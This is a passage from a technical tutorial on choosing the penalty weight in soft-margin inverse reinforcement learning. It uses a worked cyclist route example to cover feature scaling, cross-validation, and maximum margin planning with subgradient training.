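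At C = 4, the mistake's slack is 1, so the two roads at the fifth junction tie. Under the inferred reward, her choice there is an error when C is smaller and correct when C is larger. C also affects new decisions. If a planner using this reward can have a kilometre of either feature immediately, it will choose the canal when C is below 2 and the market street when C is above 2.

Total slack falls from 4.075 at C = 0.1 to zero at C = 8, so the fit to the record keeps improving even as the reward moves away from what she wants. If she chose the market street on purpose, large values of C are better, because she then values a kilometre of market street at least as much as two kilometres of canal. Five decisions are not enough to tell which explanation is right, so choosing C requires decisions that the program has not yet used.

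### How much influence one decision can have

The optimal weights always have the form w = Σ αΔ, where each comparison has its own multiplier α between 0 and C, so C caps the influence of any one comparison. α equals C if the comparison falls short of the margin, 0 if it exceeds the margin, and can be anywhere in between if it meets the margin exactly.

In the example, the mistake's α equals C for values of C up to 8, so w₂ grows as C/2. The mistake also lowers w₁ by C, so the four correct choices need a combined influence of 1 + C to keep w₁ at 1. At C = 8, each correct choice has an influence of 2.25, compared with 8 for the mistake. A choice that conflicts with the rest of the record has the maximum influence, while one that fits the record needs little once it reaches the margin.

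*Large Margin Methods for Structured and Interdependent Output Variables* (Tsochantaridis, Joachims and colleagues, 2005) uses one slack variable per decision, so the cap applies to the combined influence of all the alternatives in that decision.

The multipliers also explain why the weights in the example change in straight lines. The weights are linear in C between the values at which some comparison reaches or leaves the margin. Hastie and colleagues use this to compute the solutions for every C by moving from one such value to the next. On a problem with 200 points, their program computed all 632 steps in 1.44 seconds, while a standard program took 9.28 seconds to solve for ten values of C. Chu and colleagues caution that the path may have too many linear pieces when the data set is large, so they solve at selected values of C instead.

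### With one feature, C changes only the scale

If the reward has a single feature, changing C cannot change which action the reward favours. The slope of the objective at w = 0 is −C Σ Δ. Since the objective is convex, the optimal w has the same sign as Σ Δ for every C above zero.

On the earlier five-junction ride, where the canal was the only feature, the differences for the four correct turnings and the slip add up to 2.43. The canal's weight is 2.43C until it reaches 1.23 at about C = 0.51, and it stays at 1.23 for every larger C. The inferred reward favours the canal throughout.

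In the variant where the missed turning led to six stretches of canal, the differences add up to −0.56, so the inferred reward penalises canals whatever the value of C. When one large slip outweighs the correct choices in a one-feature problem, adjusting the penalty weight will not help.

### What a given value of C means

The effect of C depends on the margin, the units of the features, the number of decisions and the horizon. The first three dependencies follow from a change of variables.

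With a margin of m, the program minimises ½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, m − w·Δ). Writing w = mu turns this into

m² [½‖u‖² + (C/m) Σ max(0, 1 − u·Δ)].

The factor m² does not affect the location of the minimum, so the solution is m times the solution for a margin of 1 with penalty weight C/m. In the five-decision example, a margin of 2 with C = 2 gives w = (2, 1), which is twice the solution for a margin of 1 with C = 1.

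This rule also matters when researchers want worse alternatives to count for more. Tsochantaridis and colleagues compare two ways to do this, using a loss that measures how bad each alternative is. If the loss multiplies the slack, doubling all the losses and halving C leaves the weights unchanged. If the loss sets the margin, keeping the weights unchanged requires rescaling the features as well as changing C.

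Multiplying all the features by k replaces Δ with kΔ. Writing u = kw turns the objective into

(1/k²) [½‖u‖² + k²C Σ max(0, 1 − u·Δ)].

Multiplying the features by k gives the same reward, in the original units, as replacing C with k²C. Recording the cyclist's distances in hundreds of metres instead of kilometres makes the features ten times as large, so C = 0.1 acts like C = 10. The inferred weights per kilometre change from (0.3, 0.05) to (1, 4), and the program fits the mistake in full.

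Changing the units of one feature also changes its importance relative to the others. If only the market street is measured in hundreds of metres, the mistake has Δ = (−1, 5), and for small C the weights are (3C, 5C). A kilometre of market street is then worth 50C and a kilometre of canal 3C. The ratio of market street to canal has risen from one sixth to almost 17, although the cyclist's behaviour is the same. The penalty ½‖w‖² treats the weights on all features equally, so a feature with larger numbers can have the same effect on the predicted choices with a smaller penalty.

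The effect of C depends on the number of decisions because the program adds up the slacks. If the record contains the same five decisions eight times, the slack term is eight times as large, and C = 1 acts like C = 8. So with more data and the same share of mistakes, the program fits the mistakes more closely.

Many formulations avoid this effect by using the average slack, including those of Tsochantaridis and colleagues and of Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) in *Maximum Margin Planning*. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* uses the sum. The same value of C therefore penalizes slack differently in different papers. With average slack, the turning points in the five-decision example move from 1/3 and 8 to 5/3 and 40.

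Longer horizons enlarge the feature totals. A feature that equals 1 at every step has a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 for γ = 0.5, 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. If every feature difference also grew fivefold between γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the change would have the same effect as multiplying C by 25.

In practice they rarely do, because γ also changes the balance between near and distant rewards. With γ = 0.9 in the five-decision example, the correct choices have Δ = (1.8, 0) and the mistake has Δ = (−1, 0.9). The program then fits the mistake in full at C = 1.92 instead of 8.

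### Scaling, averaging and searching

Feature scaling comes before the choice of C because it changes the effect of any given value of C. *A Practical Guide to Support Vector Classification* (Hsu, Chang and Lin, 2003) recommends scaling each feature to a range such as 0 to 1 or −1 to 1. On a physics data set, scaling raised test accuracy from 66.9% to 96.2% with the default settings, and searching over C and one other parameter raised it to 96.9%. On a vehicle data set, scaling raised accuracy only from 2.4% to 12.2%, and the search then raised it to 87.8%.

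Held-out data need the same scaling factors as the training data. In another of their examples, scaling the two sets separately gave 69.2% accuracy, compared with 89.4% when both used the same factors.

Dividing a reward feature by a constant only changes its units, but subtracting a constant adds a fixed reward or penalty to every step. That fixed amount cancels when both actions lead to equally long futures, though it changes the comparison if one route gets the cyclist home sooner.

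The learned reward also depends on the divisor used to scale each feature. In the five-decision example, canal amounts run from 0 to 2 and market-street amounts from 0 to 1. When C is small, dividing by these ranges makes a kilometre of market street worth two thirds of a kilometre of canal, up from one sixth. Dividing instead by the root mean square of the feature differences raises this to 3.3 kilometres of canal, because market street appears in only one of the five comparisons. The mistake then counts as a correct choice even when C is very small. Dividing by the feature's range is safer when some features rarely differ between actions.

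Averaging the slack makes C comparable between records of different lengths. The best C may still depend on the amount of data, because a fixed C gives the penalty on the weights as much influence after a thousand decisions as after ten.

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, in *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction*, average the slack but set λ = 1/(200N) for N training examples in a handwriting task. This cancels the averaging and puts a fixed weight of 200 on the summed slack. Their error bound for a version that learns from one example at a time uses a λ that falls roughly as 1/√N. The weight on average slack then grows as √N, and the weight on summed slack falls as 1/√N.

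Letting the penalty on the weights shrink as the record grows makes sense when mistakes are random, because random mistakes tend to cancel out over a long record. A longer record does not correct a repeated mistake, such as a cyclist missing the same turning every evening.

A logarithmic grid makes sense for choosing C because margins, units and the amount of data all multiply its effect by some factor. Hsu and colleagues suggest trying 2⁻⁵, 2⁻³, ..., 2¹⁵, then using a finer grid around the best value. In their worked example, the finer grid raised accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.6%.

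Chu and colleagues give a starting point for the grid. With summed slack, every comparison falls short of the margin if C is below 1/(N × the largest ‖Δ‖²), which they treat as underfitting. Values below this bound are also redundant because they change only the reward's scale. In the five-decision example, the largest ‖Δ‖² is 1.25, so the search can start at C = 1/(5 × 1.25) = 0.16. If C doubles at each step, the seventh value is 10.24, where all the slack is zero and raising C further doesn't change the weights.

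If some slack always remains, the search can stop once the weights no longer change, and Chu and colleagues base their stopping rule on this. One repeated result is not enough, because the weights can stay constant over a range of C and then change again. For example, with one feature and two recorded choices, one with Δ = 1 and the other with Δ = 0.1, the weight stays at 1 between C = 0.91 and C = 10, then rises to 10 by C = 100.

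A reported value of C is useful to others only if the paper also gives the margin, the feature scaling, the discount factor and whether the slack is summed or averaged. *Maximum Margin Planning* says only that its experiments used "reasonable values for regularization".

### Linear or squared slack

The program can also penalise the square of each slack, minimising

½‖w‖² + (C/2) Σ ξ².

Under a squared penalty, a slack of 0.1 is penalized a hundredth as much as a slack of 1, and a slack of 6 is penalized 36 times as much. Each comparison has influence α = Cξ, which has no cap, so a large violation can have far more influence than a small one. Under the linear penalty, both have influence C.

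Tsochantaridis and colleagues show that squared slack is equivalent to a hard margin with a small change to the products between feature differences. The change amounts to giving each decision a private feature that no other decision shares. With summed slack, this feature has size 1/√C, and the program can use it to explain a choice that the real features do not. As C grows, the private feature shrinks, and using it to explain a choice adds more to the objective. In the five-decision example, at C = 4 the private feature has size 0.5, the same as the market-street difference, so each supplies half of what the mistake needs to meet its margin.

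Solving the example with squared slack gives w = (0.55, 0.62) at C = 1, (0.82, 2.43) at C = 8 and (0.98, 3.80) at C = 100. The mistake's two roads tie at C = 2.75, compared with C = 4 under the other penalty, so a value of C chosen for one penalty does not suit the other. As C rises, both penalties raise the value of a kilometre of market street from one sixth of that of a kilometre of canal towards four times it, so a search over C offers nearly the same choice of preferences with either penalty.

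The penalties differ more when the constraints conflict. On the earlier ride with one feature, linear slack with a large C gives w = 1.23, with a slack of 2 on the slip and none on the correct choices. With squared slack, w approaches 0.74, which reduces the largest violation, the slip's, to 1.6 but leaves each correct choice with a slack of 0.4.

The squared slack penalty has no corner at the margin, so ordinary gradient methods apply directly. Changing the margin from 1 to m multiplies the weights by m, with no adjustment to C. A drawback is that the weights may approach their limit without reaching it as C grows, as they do in the five-decision example, so a search over C needs a tolerance for deciding when to stop.

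Both penalties are in use. *Maximum Margin Planning* allows either and uses squared slack in its route-planning experiments. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* penalises violations of its optimality conditions with a squared hinge and separately allows 0.1 for the demonstrators' suboptimality.

Linear slack is safer for a demonstrator who is usually careful but occasionally makes a large mistake, because it limits each comparison's influence by capping α. It does not cap Δ, so a mistake with a large feature difference, like the missed six-stretch path, still affects the weights strongly. Squared slack suits a demonstrator whose choices are all slightly imprecise, because it penalizes small shortfalls very little.

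## Choosing the penalty weight by cross-validation

Total slack on the training record never rises as C grows, so choosing the C with the least slack would always mean choosing the largest. Cross-validation fits the reward to part of the record and tests it on the rest. A large C then scores well only if the preferences inferred from odd choices also help predict other choices.

### The procedure

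1. Divide the demonstrations into K parts of similar size, called folds. Five or ten is usual.
2. For each C on the grid, solve the soft-margin program K times, leaving out a different fold each time.
3. Score each solution on the fold it left out.
4. Average the K scores for each C and choose the C with the best average.
5. Solve the program once more on the whole record with that C.

Testing five values of C with five folds takes 25 fits, plus a final fit with the chosen C. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* describes this kind of search as a bilevel program, in which an inner problem fits the weights for a given setting and an outer problem picks the setting with the lowest validation loss. Because C is the only setting here, a grid search is enough for the outer problem.

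The final fit on all the data uses K/(K − 1) times as many decisions as each fit during K-fold cross-validation. If the objective uses the sum of the slacks, C should be multiplied by (K − 1)/K for the final fit, which is 0.8 for five folds. If it uses their average, C can stay the same.

### What to hold out

Single steps make poor test data because steps from the same ride share a future. Let μₜ be the discounted feature total from step t of a recorded ride onwards. Then

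μₜ = φ(sₜ) + γμₜ₊₁.

If a random split puts step t in the test fold and step t + 1 in the training folds, most of the test total is already in the training data. A detour near the end of a ride changes the totals of every earlier decision in both the training and test folds, so one accident can look like a pattern that holds up on new data. Putting all the steps of a ride in the same fold prevents this.

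Holding out whole rides is still not enough if the reward must work for other people or in other places. A cyclist's habits appear in all her rides, so testing how well the reward fits other cyclists requires holding out every ride by some of the cyclists. Testing it for new towns likewise requires holding out every ride from some of the towns.

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) inferred route preferences from 110 million trips and split its data by date. The date split suits its purpose of recommending new trips on known roads. Its largest reward model has a separate parameter for every road segment and could learn nothing about segments absent from the training data. Its regional models did worse when tested outside their own regions, so the date split alone would have overstated how well the preferences carry over to other regions.

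The test environment can affect how much one training method appears to outperform another. In *Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning, with Application to Quadruped Locomotion*, Kolter, Abbeel and Ng taught a four-legged robot to cross rough ground with a margin-based method that combined two kinds of advice, a demonstrated path for the body and corrections to single footsteps. On the training terrain, the robot took 31.0 seconds with both kinds of advice and 33.5 seconds with footstep advice alone, which is 8% longer. On harder, unseen terrain, it took 35.3 and 45.7 seconds, a gap of about 30%.

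Leakage can also enter through the feature totals. The usual estimate, which Arora and Doshi give in their survey, averages the discounted totals over all N demonstrations. Suppose four training rides have a canal total of 1 each and the held-out ride has a total of 6. The average over the training rides is 1, but the average over all five is 2, so a program that uses the five-ride average is fitted partly to the ride that is supposed to test it. Any transition probabilities or scaling factors computed from the data can cause leakage in the same way.

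Later events in the held-out ride should not affect its score either. If the cyclist turns onto the canal path, meets a friend and rides on for another six kilometres, the turn looks better in hindsight than it did at the junction. The totals for both actions should come from the training rides, and the held-out ride should be used only to identify which action she took.

### Scores for held-out behaviour

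The simplest score is agreement, the share of held-out decisions in which the demonstrated action has the highest value under the inferred reward. It is easy to interpret and does not depend on the scale of the reward. But Arora and Doshi point out that it counts every state equally, although one wrong action in a crucial state can ruin the task.

A learned policy can also match most demonstrated steps and still produce bad routes, because errors accumulate. Ratliff and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the next step of a demonstrated path across a map. It was right 70 to 85% of the time, yet its paths matched the demonstrations poorly. If errors were independent, a ten-step path would have only a 3 to 20% chance of containing none.

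Held-out hinge loss can distinguish between rewards that predict the same actions, but it depends on their scale. When a reward predicts badly, shrinking it lowers the loss without changing any prediction. The zero reward has a loss of 1 per decision, so a fitted reward with a higher average loss does worse than it.

Another option is to plan a whole route with the inferred reward and compare it with the demonstrated one. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* used two such scores. One counts exact matches, and the other divides the number of road segments the two routes share by the number that appear in either. The two scores can disagree. For driving, a maximum-margin method with a linear reward matched 42.4% of routes exactly, compared with 40.3% for taking the fastest route. Its overlap was slightly lower, at 65.3% against 65.7%. Exact matching is harsh on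 long routes, which averaged about 100 segments here. Overlap gives credit for near misses, but it also gives credit to a route that is wrong only at the one turning that mattered.

Researchers would most like to score the learned policy by its true return, which is its value under the demonstrator's real reward. Arora and Doshi recommend using the gap between that value and the value of the demonstrator's policy, because the gap is zero whenever both policies are optimal, even if they choose different actions. Either score can be computed only in a simulation with a known reward.

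Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, object that researchers often tune imitation methods on the true return, even though nobody would need to imitate if that reward were available. They trained more than 10,000 agents on nine simulated control tasks, selected settings using various substitute scores, and measured the selected agents' true returns. Comparing the states that the agent and the demonstrator visited worked best and led to returns close to the demonstrator's. Comparing actions did worse, and the return under the learned reward was usually worse still. This is unsurprising, since in a margin program that return can rise simply because a larger C makes the weights larger.

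These results favour comparing routes rather than single actions when a planner is available, but they come from other imitation methods and from competent demonstrators. Hussenot and colleagues leave suboptimal demonstrations as an open question. *DataMIL* (2025), a method for choosing which demonstrations to train a robot on, offers some evidence from four simulated tasks with both expert and suboptimal demonstrations. Selecting data with a substitute score led to only slightly less success on these tasks than selecting it with actual trials.

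In the control tasks, scores on the training demonstrations selected settings about as well as scores on held-out ones, but this finding should not be applied to C. Hussenot and colleagues suggest this was because most of their scores were not the quantity that the methods optimised. The soft-margin program does minimise hinge loss, so hinge loss on the training demonstrations is useless for choosing C.

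### One split of the five-decision example

The training data are the five decisions from the previous section, four choices of the canal and one missed turning. The cyclist makes two more decisions on another evening. At one junction, she takes a road that leads to 2 km of canal path one step later, rather than one that leads to 0.8 km of market street. With γ = 0.5, this choice has Δ = (1, −0.4). At the other junction, she again chooses a road that leads to 2 km of canal path, but the alternative leads to 2 km of market street, so Δ = (1, −1).

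| C | Inferred weights (canal, market street) | Held-out hinge loss | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.3, 0.05) | 1.47 | 2 of 2 |
| 1/3 | (1, 0.17) | 0.23 | 2 of 2 |
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 0.70 | 2 of 2 |
| 4 | (1, 2) | 2.80 | 1 of 2 |
| 8 | (1, 4) | 5.60 | 0 of 2 |

Cross-validation by hinge loss selects C = 1/3. Agreement rules out C = 4 and C = 8 but does not distinguish among the other three values. Between C = 0.1 and C = 1/3, only the scale of the reward changes, which cannot affect agreement. Hinge loss is lower at 1/3 than at 0.1 only because the larger reward comes closer to meeting the margin.

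Choosing C by training slack would have given C = 8, but two ordinary decisions were enough to show that the weight on market street was wrong, because both involve that feature. Refitting on all seven decisions with C = 1/3 gives w = (1, 0), and the missed turning no longer affects the inferred preferences.

### Errors that recur

Suppose instead that the cyclist misses the same turning every evening, and that the held-out data contain four more copies of the mistake alongside the two decisions above. The total hinge losses for the same five values of C become 6.57, 7.90, 7.70, 6.80 and 5.60, with the lowest at C = 8. If a tie counts as half a correct prediction, the five fits predict 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4 of the six actions correctly, so agreement also selects C = 8. Refitting on all eleven decisions leaves the weights at (1, 4), so a kilometre of market street counts as much as four kilometres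 of canal.

The calculation is correct. Cross-validation measures how well a reward predicts behaviour, and a reward that overvalues the market street does predict a rider who keeps missing that turning. Validation filters out errors that do not recur, because the held-out data does not support them. But recurring errors are as predictable as preferences, so observing choices alone is not enough to distinguish them.

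The zero reward would score 6 on these six decisions, so the winning reward is barely better than none. With three copies of the mistake instead of four, the lowest total on the grid is 5.30, at C = 0.1, which is worse than the zero reward's 5. A best score close to 1 per decision suggests that no reward built from these features explains the behaviour well. A finer grid also shows a difference between the two scores in the case with four copies. The reward predicts five of the six actions between C = 4 and C = 5, while the hinge loss keeps falling up to C = 8.

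Splitting the data into folds differently can still filter out some recurring errors. Splitting by evening puts copies of the missed turning in both the training and the test data, whereas splitting by junction puts them all in one fold. When that fold is the test data, nothing in the training data would give the market street a positive weight. When it is in the training data, any such weight is tested only at other junctions, where it makes the predictions worse. Large values of C then lose their advantage. This works for an error tied to one place, such as a badly signed turning, but not if shop windows distract the cyclist wherever she passes them.

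A road in Nottingham provides an example of the same mechanism. The map used in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* wrongly marked one segment as private property because of a gate, although the gate is never closed. Drivers kept using the road, so the model learned a large positive reward for the segment. This improved the routes because the error was in the map, not the driving, but the reward is meaningless as a description of what drivers want. The paper concedes that its policy will also learn some rewards that do not reflect users' real preferences, even after considerable effort to remove poor routes from the data.

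### Few demonstrations and flat curves

Researchers often have too few demonstrations to set many aside. With only the five original decisions, each from a different ride, the natural design is to leave out one at a time. Leaving out a correct choice means training on the other three and the mistake. Leaving out the mistake means training on the four correct choices, which contain no market street at all. The average held-out hinge losses are:

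| C | 0.1 | 1/3 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The curve is flat from C = 1 upwards, and agreement is four out of five at every value. But the rewards differ greatly over the flat range, where the weight on market street rises from 0.5 to 4. This difference cannot show up in any held-out decision because only the missed turning involves that feature.

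A flat cross-validation curve can mean that C hardly matters or that the data cannot show how it matters. Comparing the rewards learned with different values of C along the flat stretch helps to tell which. If a planner would make the same choices with each reward, any of these values will do. If not, the researcher needs demonstrations that vary the features that the rewards weight differently.

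The one-standard-error rule gives a default, which is the most strongly regularised setting (here the smallest C) whose average loss is within one standard error of the best. In the example, the five losses at C = 1 are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 2, with a mean of 0.40. Their standard deviation is 0.89, and dividing by √5 gives a standard error of 0.40. Any average up to 0.80 therefore qualifies, and the smallest C that meets this limit is 1/3.

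In inverse reinforcement learning, the rule treats an odd choice as a mistake unless there is evidence that it was deliberate. This is sensible for a demonstrator who is usually careful, but it can miss a real preference that appears in only a few situations. The standard error is also a rough estimate, because the folds share most of their training data.

Hussenot and colleagues also tested tuning on other tasks where the true reward is known, which avoids holding out demonstrations for validation. On average this did worse than comparing visited states on the task itself, and some transfers failed badly. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the demonstrator 1, one adversarial method scored 1.03 on a simulated four-legged walker with settings tuned for that task, but 0.12 on the walker with settings tuned for a one-legged hopper. Transferring C is also a problem because its meaning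 changes when the features or the horizon change.

Qu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization*, choose the complexity of the reward model without held-out data, so all the demonstrations can be used for fitting. They pick the class of reward functions that minimizes the sum of two terms. The first estimates from the demonstrations how much a small change of policy would raise the reward, which should be close to zero if the demonstrator is optimal. The second is a bound on how easily the class could fit random noise. But the first term counts any room for improvement as error in the reward, so a demonstrator's mistakes will push the choice towards more complex rewards.

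### Nested validation

The best score in a search is usually too optimistic, because the search picks whichever setting happened to suit the test data. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* lists "Validation reuse can overfit" among the limitations of tuning.

The bias from choosing the best-scoring value of C depends on the amount of held-out data. With 36 held-out routes and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points. If the scores of ten equally good settings were independent, the best would look about 13 points better than it is. Neighbouring values of C produce similar rewards, so their scores are correlated and the actual bias is smaller.

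Choosing C and reporting performance on the same folds gives an optimistic estimate. Nested validation removes this bias by adding an outer set of folds. For each outer fold, the whole procedure, including the choice of C, runs on the remaining data, and the result is tested once on the outer fold. With five folds at each level and five values of C, this takes 130 fits, including one refit per outer fold. Both levels must keep the same units whole, such as trajectories, or leakage between the inner folds will distort the choice of C.

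The result is an estimate for the procedure rather than for one particular C, because different outer folds may select different values. If the selected values range from 1/3 to 8, the record is not enough to tell whether the cyclist likes the market street.

The outer folds matter less for very large data sets. The Google Maps comparison appears to have used the same 360,000 validation routes to choose settings and to compare methods. With that many routes, the bias from picking the best of ten settings would be at most about 0.13 percentage points. A bias that large would still be more than half of the best method's 0.23-point lead for driving.

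### How published studies set the weight

Margin-based studies report little about this choice. The λ that Ratliff and colleagues derive for learning from one example at a time depends on more than the number of examples n. With features of norm at most 1 in each state, it is

λ = √(1 + ln n) / (‖w*‖√n),

where w* is a reward that meets the full margin on every example. Nobody knows ‖w*‖ in advance, and if the demonstrator's mistakes contradict the other examples, no such reward exists, so the formula cannot replace validation.

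Kolter and colleagues had to set two penalty weights, one for demonstrated paths and one for single actions. They reasoned that if one step of the path typically took t low-level actions, a unit of slack on the path should be penalized t times as heavily as a unit of slack on an action. With this ratio fixed, they found the results "generally insensitive" to the overall scale of the penalties. They measured the true suboptimality of the learned policy on 25 held-out environments after each round of training and averaged over ten runs.

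Their finding is encouraging but narrow. In the grid worlds, the true reward was a weighted sum of the 40 known features, so one set of weights could explain good behaviour everywhere. C matters most when demonstrations conflict, and the grid-world demonstrations probably conflicted little. The robot data consisted of one path and 20 footsteps, collected in about ten minutes on a single terrain, which is too little to divide meaningfully into folds.

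*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* tuned its methods on nine metropolitan areas before training the best one worldwide. For the maximum-margin method, it tried margins of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, two learning rates for the linear and neural-network rewards, and two lengths of training. It did not tune a penalty weight C on slack. With a squared penalty on the reward weights, tripling the margin would affect preferences in the same way as dividing C by three. Here the linear and neural-network rewards instead started from hand-tuned values, so the margin's effect depended on its size relative to those values. The published results give only one score for each method and type of reward, so they don't show how sensitive the method is to the margin.

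## Comparing whole trajectories: maximum margin planning

The program with one slack per action requires the demonstrator's choice in every state, because it calculates the value of each alternative from what she would do afterwards. A recorded ride covers only the junctions she passed, so if she rode straight on, it doesn't show what she would have done after turning left. Comparing whole routes avoids this problem because it requires only the feature totals of her route and of the other routes between the same two points, and a map supplies both.

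Comparing whole routes also lets each demonstration have its own map, start and goal, because the reward depends on features that the maps share. The method needs a fast planner because training runs it many times. For routes on a map, the standard search algorithm A* is usually fast enough.

### Abbeel and Ng's margin, without slack

Abbeel and Ng compared whole policies in 2004. Their algorithm starts with one arbitrary policy and repeats three steps:

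1. Find the reward weights, with ‖w‖ at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest possible margin t.
2. Stop if t is no greater than a small tolerance ε.
3. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights and add it to the list.

The first step maximises t subject to w·Δ ≥ t for each policy on the list, where Δ is the demonstrator's feature totals minus that policy's. This is a hard-margin support vector machine that separates the demonstrator's feature totals from those of the listed policies.

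When the loop stops, some random mixture of the policies, which picks one policy for each whole run, has feature totals within ε of the demonstrator's. Value is linear in these totals, so under any reward with weights of length 1 or less, including the unknown true one, the mixture has a value at most ε below that of the demonstrator's policy. With k features, the number of rounds grows at most in proportion to k/((1 − γ)²ε²), up to a logarithmic factor. Abbeel and Ng also bound the number of recorded trajectories needed. For ten features between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, about 12,000 are enough for the guarantee to hold with 95% probability.

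Abbeel and Ng assume that the demonstrator is trying to maximise a reward "without necessarily succeeding". Their guarantee holds for an imperfect demonstrator, but the weights may carry no information about her preferences. On the five-junction ride with one missed turning, the cyclist's canal total is 3.24. Against a rider who always takes the road, the first step gives w = 1 and a margin of 3.24. The best policy for w = 1 always takes the path and collects 4.05. A positive w then ranks the always-path rider above her, and a negative w ranks the always-road rider above her, so the program can only return w = 0 and t = 0, and the loop stops. The mixture that matches her total always takes the path on four rides out of five and always takes the road on the fifth.

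Ng and Russell's softened algorithm returned w = 1 on the same ride because it adds up the comparisons, whereas Abbeel and Ng's margin depends only on the strongest rival. Abbeel and Ng suggest that a designer could inspect the listed policies and pick one, since at least one is at most ε worse than the demonstrator's. Here the always-path policy is better than hers, but the designer would already have to know that she likes canals to choose it.

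In *Learning to Search* (2009), Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell argue against matching feature totals. Demonstrators are rarely optimal in the planner's model of the world, so almost no optimal policy has exactly their totals. Infinitely many mixtures of policies match the totals, and these mixtures can behave very differently. The maximum-entropy method uses a probability model to remove this ambiguity.

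### One slack per route, and a margin that grows with the difference

Maximum margin planning, which Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich introduced in 2006, gives each demonstrated route one slack variable and compares it with every other route on its map. Let Δᵢ(y) be the feature totals of demonstration i minus those of another route y. For n demonstrations, the program minimises

½‖w‖² + (C/n) Σ ξᵢ

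subject to w·Δᵢ(y) ≥ Lᵢ(y) − ξᵢ for every route y on map i.

The loss Lᵢ(y) measures how far y departs from the demonstration, and it replaces the fixed margin of 1. The simplest loss counts the places that y visits and the demonstrator did not. Ratliff and colleagues got somewhat better results with a smoothed count, in which places near the demonstrated route add less to the loss. The loss can be any non-negative function that is a sum over single steps.

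In the paper, γ is the penalty weight C, not the discount factor, λ is 1/C, and ζ is the slack. The discount factor has no symbol because the transition probabilities absorb it.

The cyclist's ride shows why the margin should vary. Suppose every other route had to earn at least 1 less reward than hers. One route matches hers except that it takes the turning she missed, so for positive w the slack is at least 1 + 0.81w. For negative w, the always-road route makes the slack at least 1 − 3.24w, which is also above 1. The slack is therefore smallest at w = 0, and the program returns the zero reward for every C.

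Now let the loss be the number of junctions at which a rival chooses differently. Each departure from one of her four correct choices adds 1 − 0.81w to the slack that the rival requires, and taking the missed turning adds 1 + 0.81w. The strongest rival makes only the departures with a positive contribution, so

ξ = 4 max(0, 1 − 0.81w) + max(0, 1 + 0.81w).

This is the total slack of the program with one slack per action, and with C = 1 it gives the same answer, w = 1.23. The two programs agree because both roads at each junction lead to the same next junction. If a turn changed which streets she could reach later, the slack would no longer split into a separate part for each decision.

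The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) recommends maximum margin planning for imperfect demonstrators. When no reward makes the demonstrator better than every rival, they explain, Abbeel and Ng's step can return w = 0 and t = 0, whereas adding slack allows the method to find an informative reward. Their version has a single slack variable and uses only the policies that the loop has already found. The margin is a distance between policies, such as the number of states in which their actions differ.

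On the five-junction ride, the always-road rider differs from the cyclist at four junctions and the always-path rider at one, so their margins are 4 and 1. The slack is the larger of 4 − 3.24w and 1 + 0.81w, which is smallest at w = 0.74, and the program returns that weight if C is large enough. If both margins were 1, it would return zero even with the slack. The textbook credits the slack, but getting a nonzero weight on this ride also requires the scaled margin.

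### From every route to a compact program

The number of routes grows exponentially with the size of the map. On a grid of 30 × 30 cells, about 3 × 10¹⁶ routes lead from one corner to the opposite one even if every move goes right or up. But only the strongest rival matters. If fᵢ is the demonstration's feature total and fᵢ(y) that of route y, the constraints for example i reduce to

w·fᵢ + ξᵢ ≥ max over y of [w·fᵢ(y) + Lᵢ(y)].

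The right-hand side is a planning problem in which each step earns its ordinary reward plus its loss. To write it as a linear program, let ν(s,a) be the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. These numbers are non-negative, and for each state they must balance: the visits that leave equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted visits that arrive. Writing l(s,a) for the loss of one step, the planner maximises

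Σ ν(s,a) [w·φ(s,a) + l(s,a)].

This linear program has a dual, a minimisation problem with the same optimal value. With d(s) as the probability of starting in state s, the dual minimises Σ d(s)V(s) subject to

V(s) ≥ w·φ(s,a) + l(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) for every state and action.

So w·fᵢ + ξᵢ has to be at least as large as a minimum over V. That holds as soon as it is at least as large as Σ d(s)V(s) for any one allowed V. The program can therefore drop the inner minimisation and treat V as one more set of unknowns:

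minimise ½‖w‖² + (C/n) Σ ξᵢ

subject to, for every example i,

- w·fᵢ + ξᵢ ≥ Σ dᵢ(s)Vᵢ(s)
- Vᵢ(s) ≥ w·φᵢ(s,a) + lᵢ(s,a) + γ Σ Pᵢ(s′|s,a) Vᵢ(s′) for every state and action.

This is a convex quadratic program. With eight possible moves from each cell, the 30 × 30 grid needs at most 7,201 constraints per demonstration. Solving the program is still at least as hard as solving one decision process by linear programming, which is much slower than A* on a large map.

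### Training by planning

Ratliff and colleagues therefore used a method that needs only the planner. At the optimum, each slack is exactly as large as its constraint requires:

ξᵢ(w) = max over y of [w·fᵢ(y) + Lᵢ(y)] − w·fᵢ.

It can't be negative, because the demonstrated route is itself one of the routes y and has zero loss. Substituting this expression leaves a convex function of w alone, (λ/2)‖w‖² + (1/n) Σ ξᵢ(w), with λ = 1/C. The function has corners where two rivals tie. An ordinary gradient doesn't exist there, but the slope that belongs to either rival, called a subgradient, will serve. Each round of the algorithm has four steps:

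1. Add the loss to the reward of every step on each training map.
2. Run the planner on these augmented rewards to find the strongest rival for each demonstration.
3. Subtract the demonstration's feature totals from the rival's, average over the examples, and add λw. Call the result g.
4. Replace w with w − αg, where α is the step size.

A feature's weight increases if the demonstrated route has more of that feature than the rival route, and decreases if it has less. During training, the loss makes it harder for the demonstrated route to score highest, because it adds reward for departing from that route.

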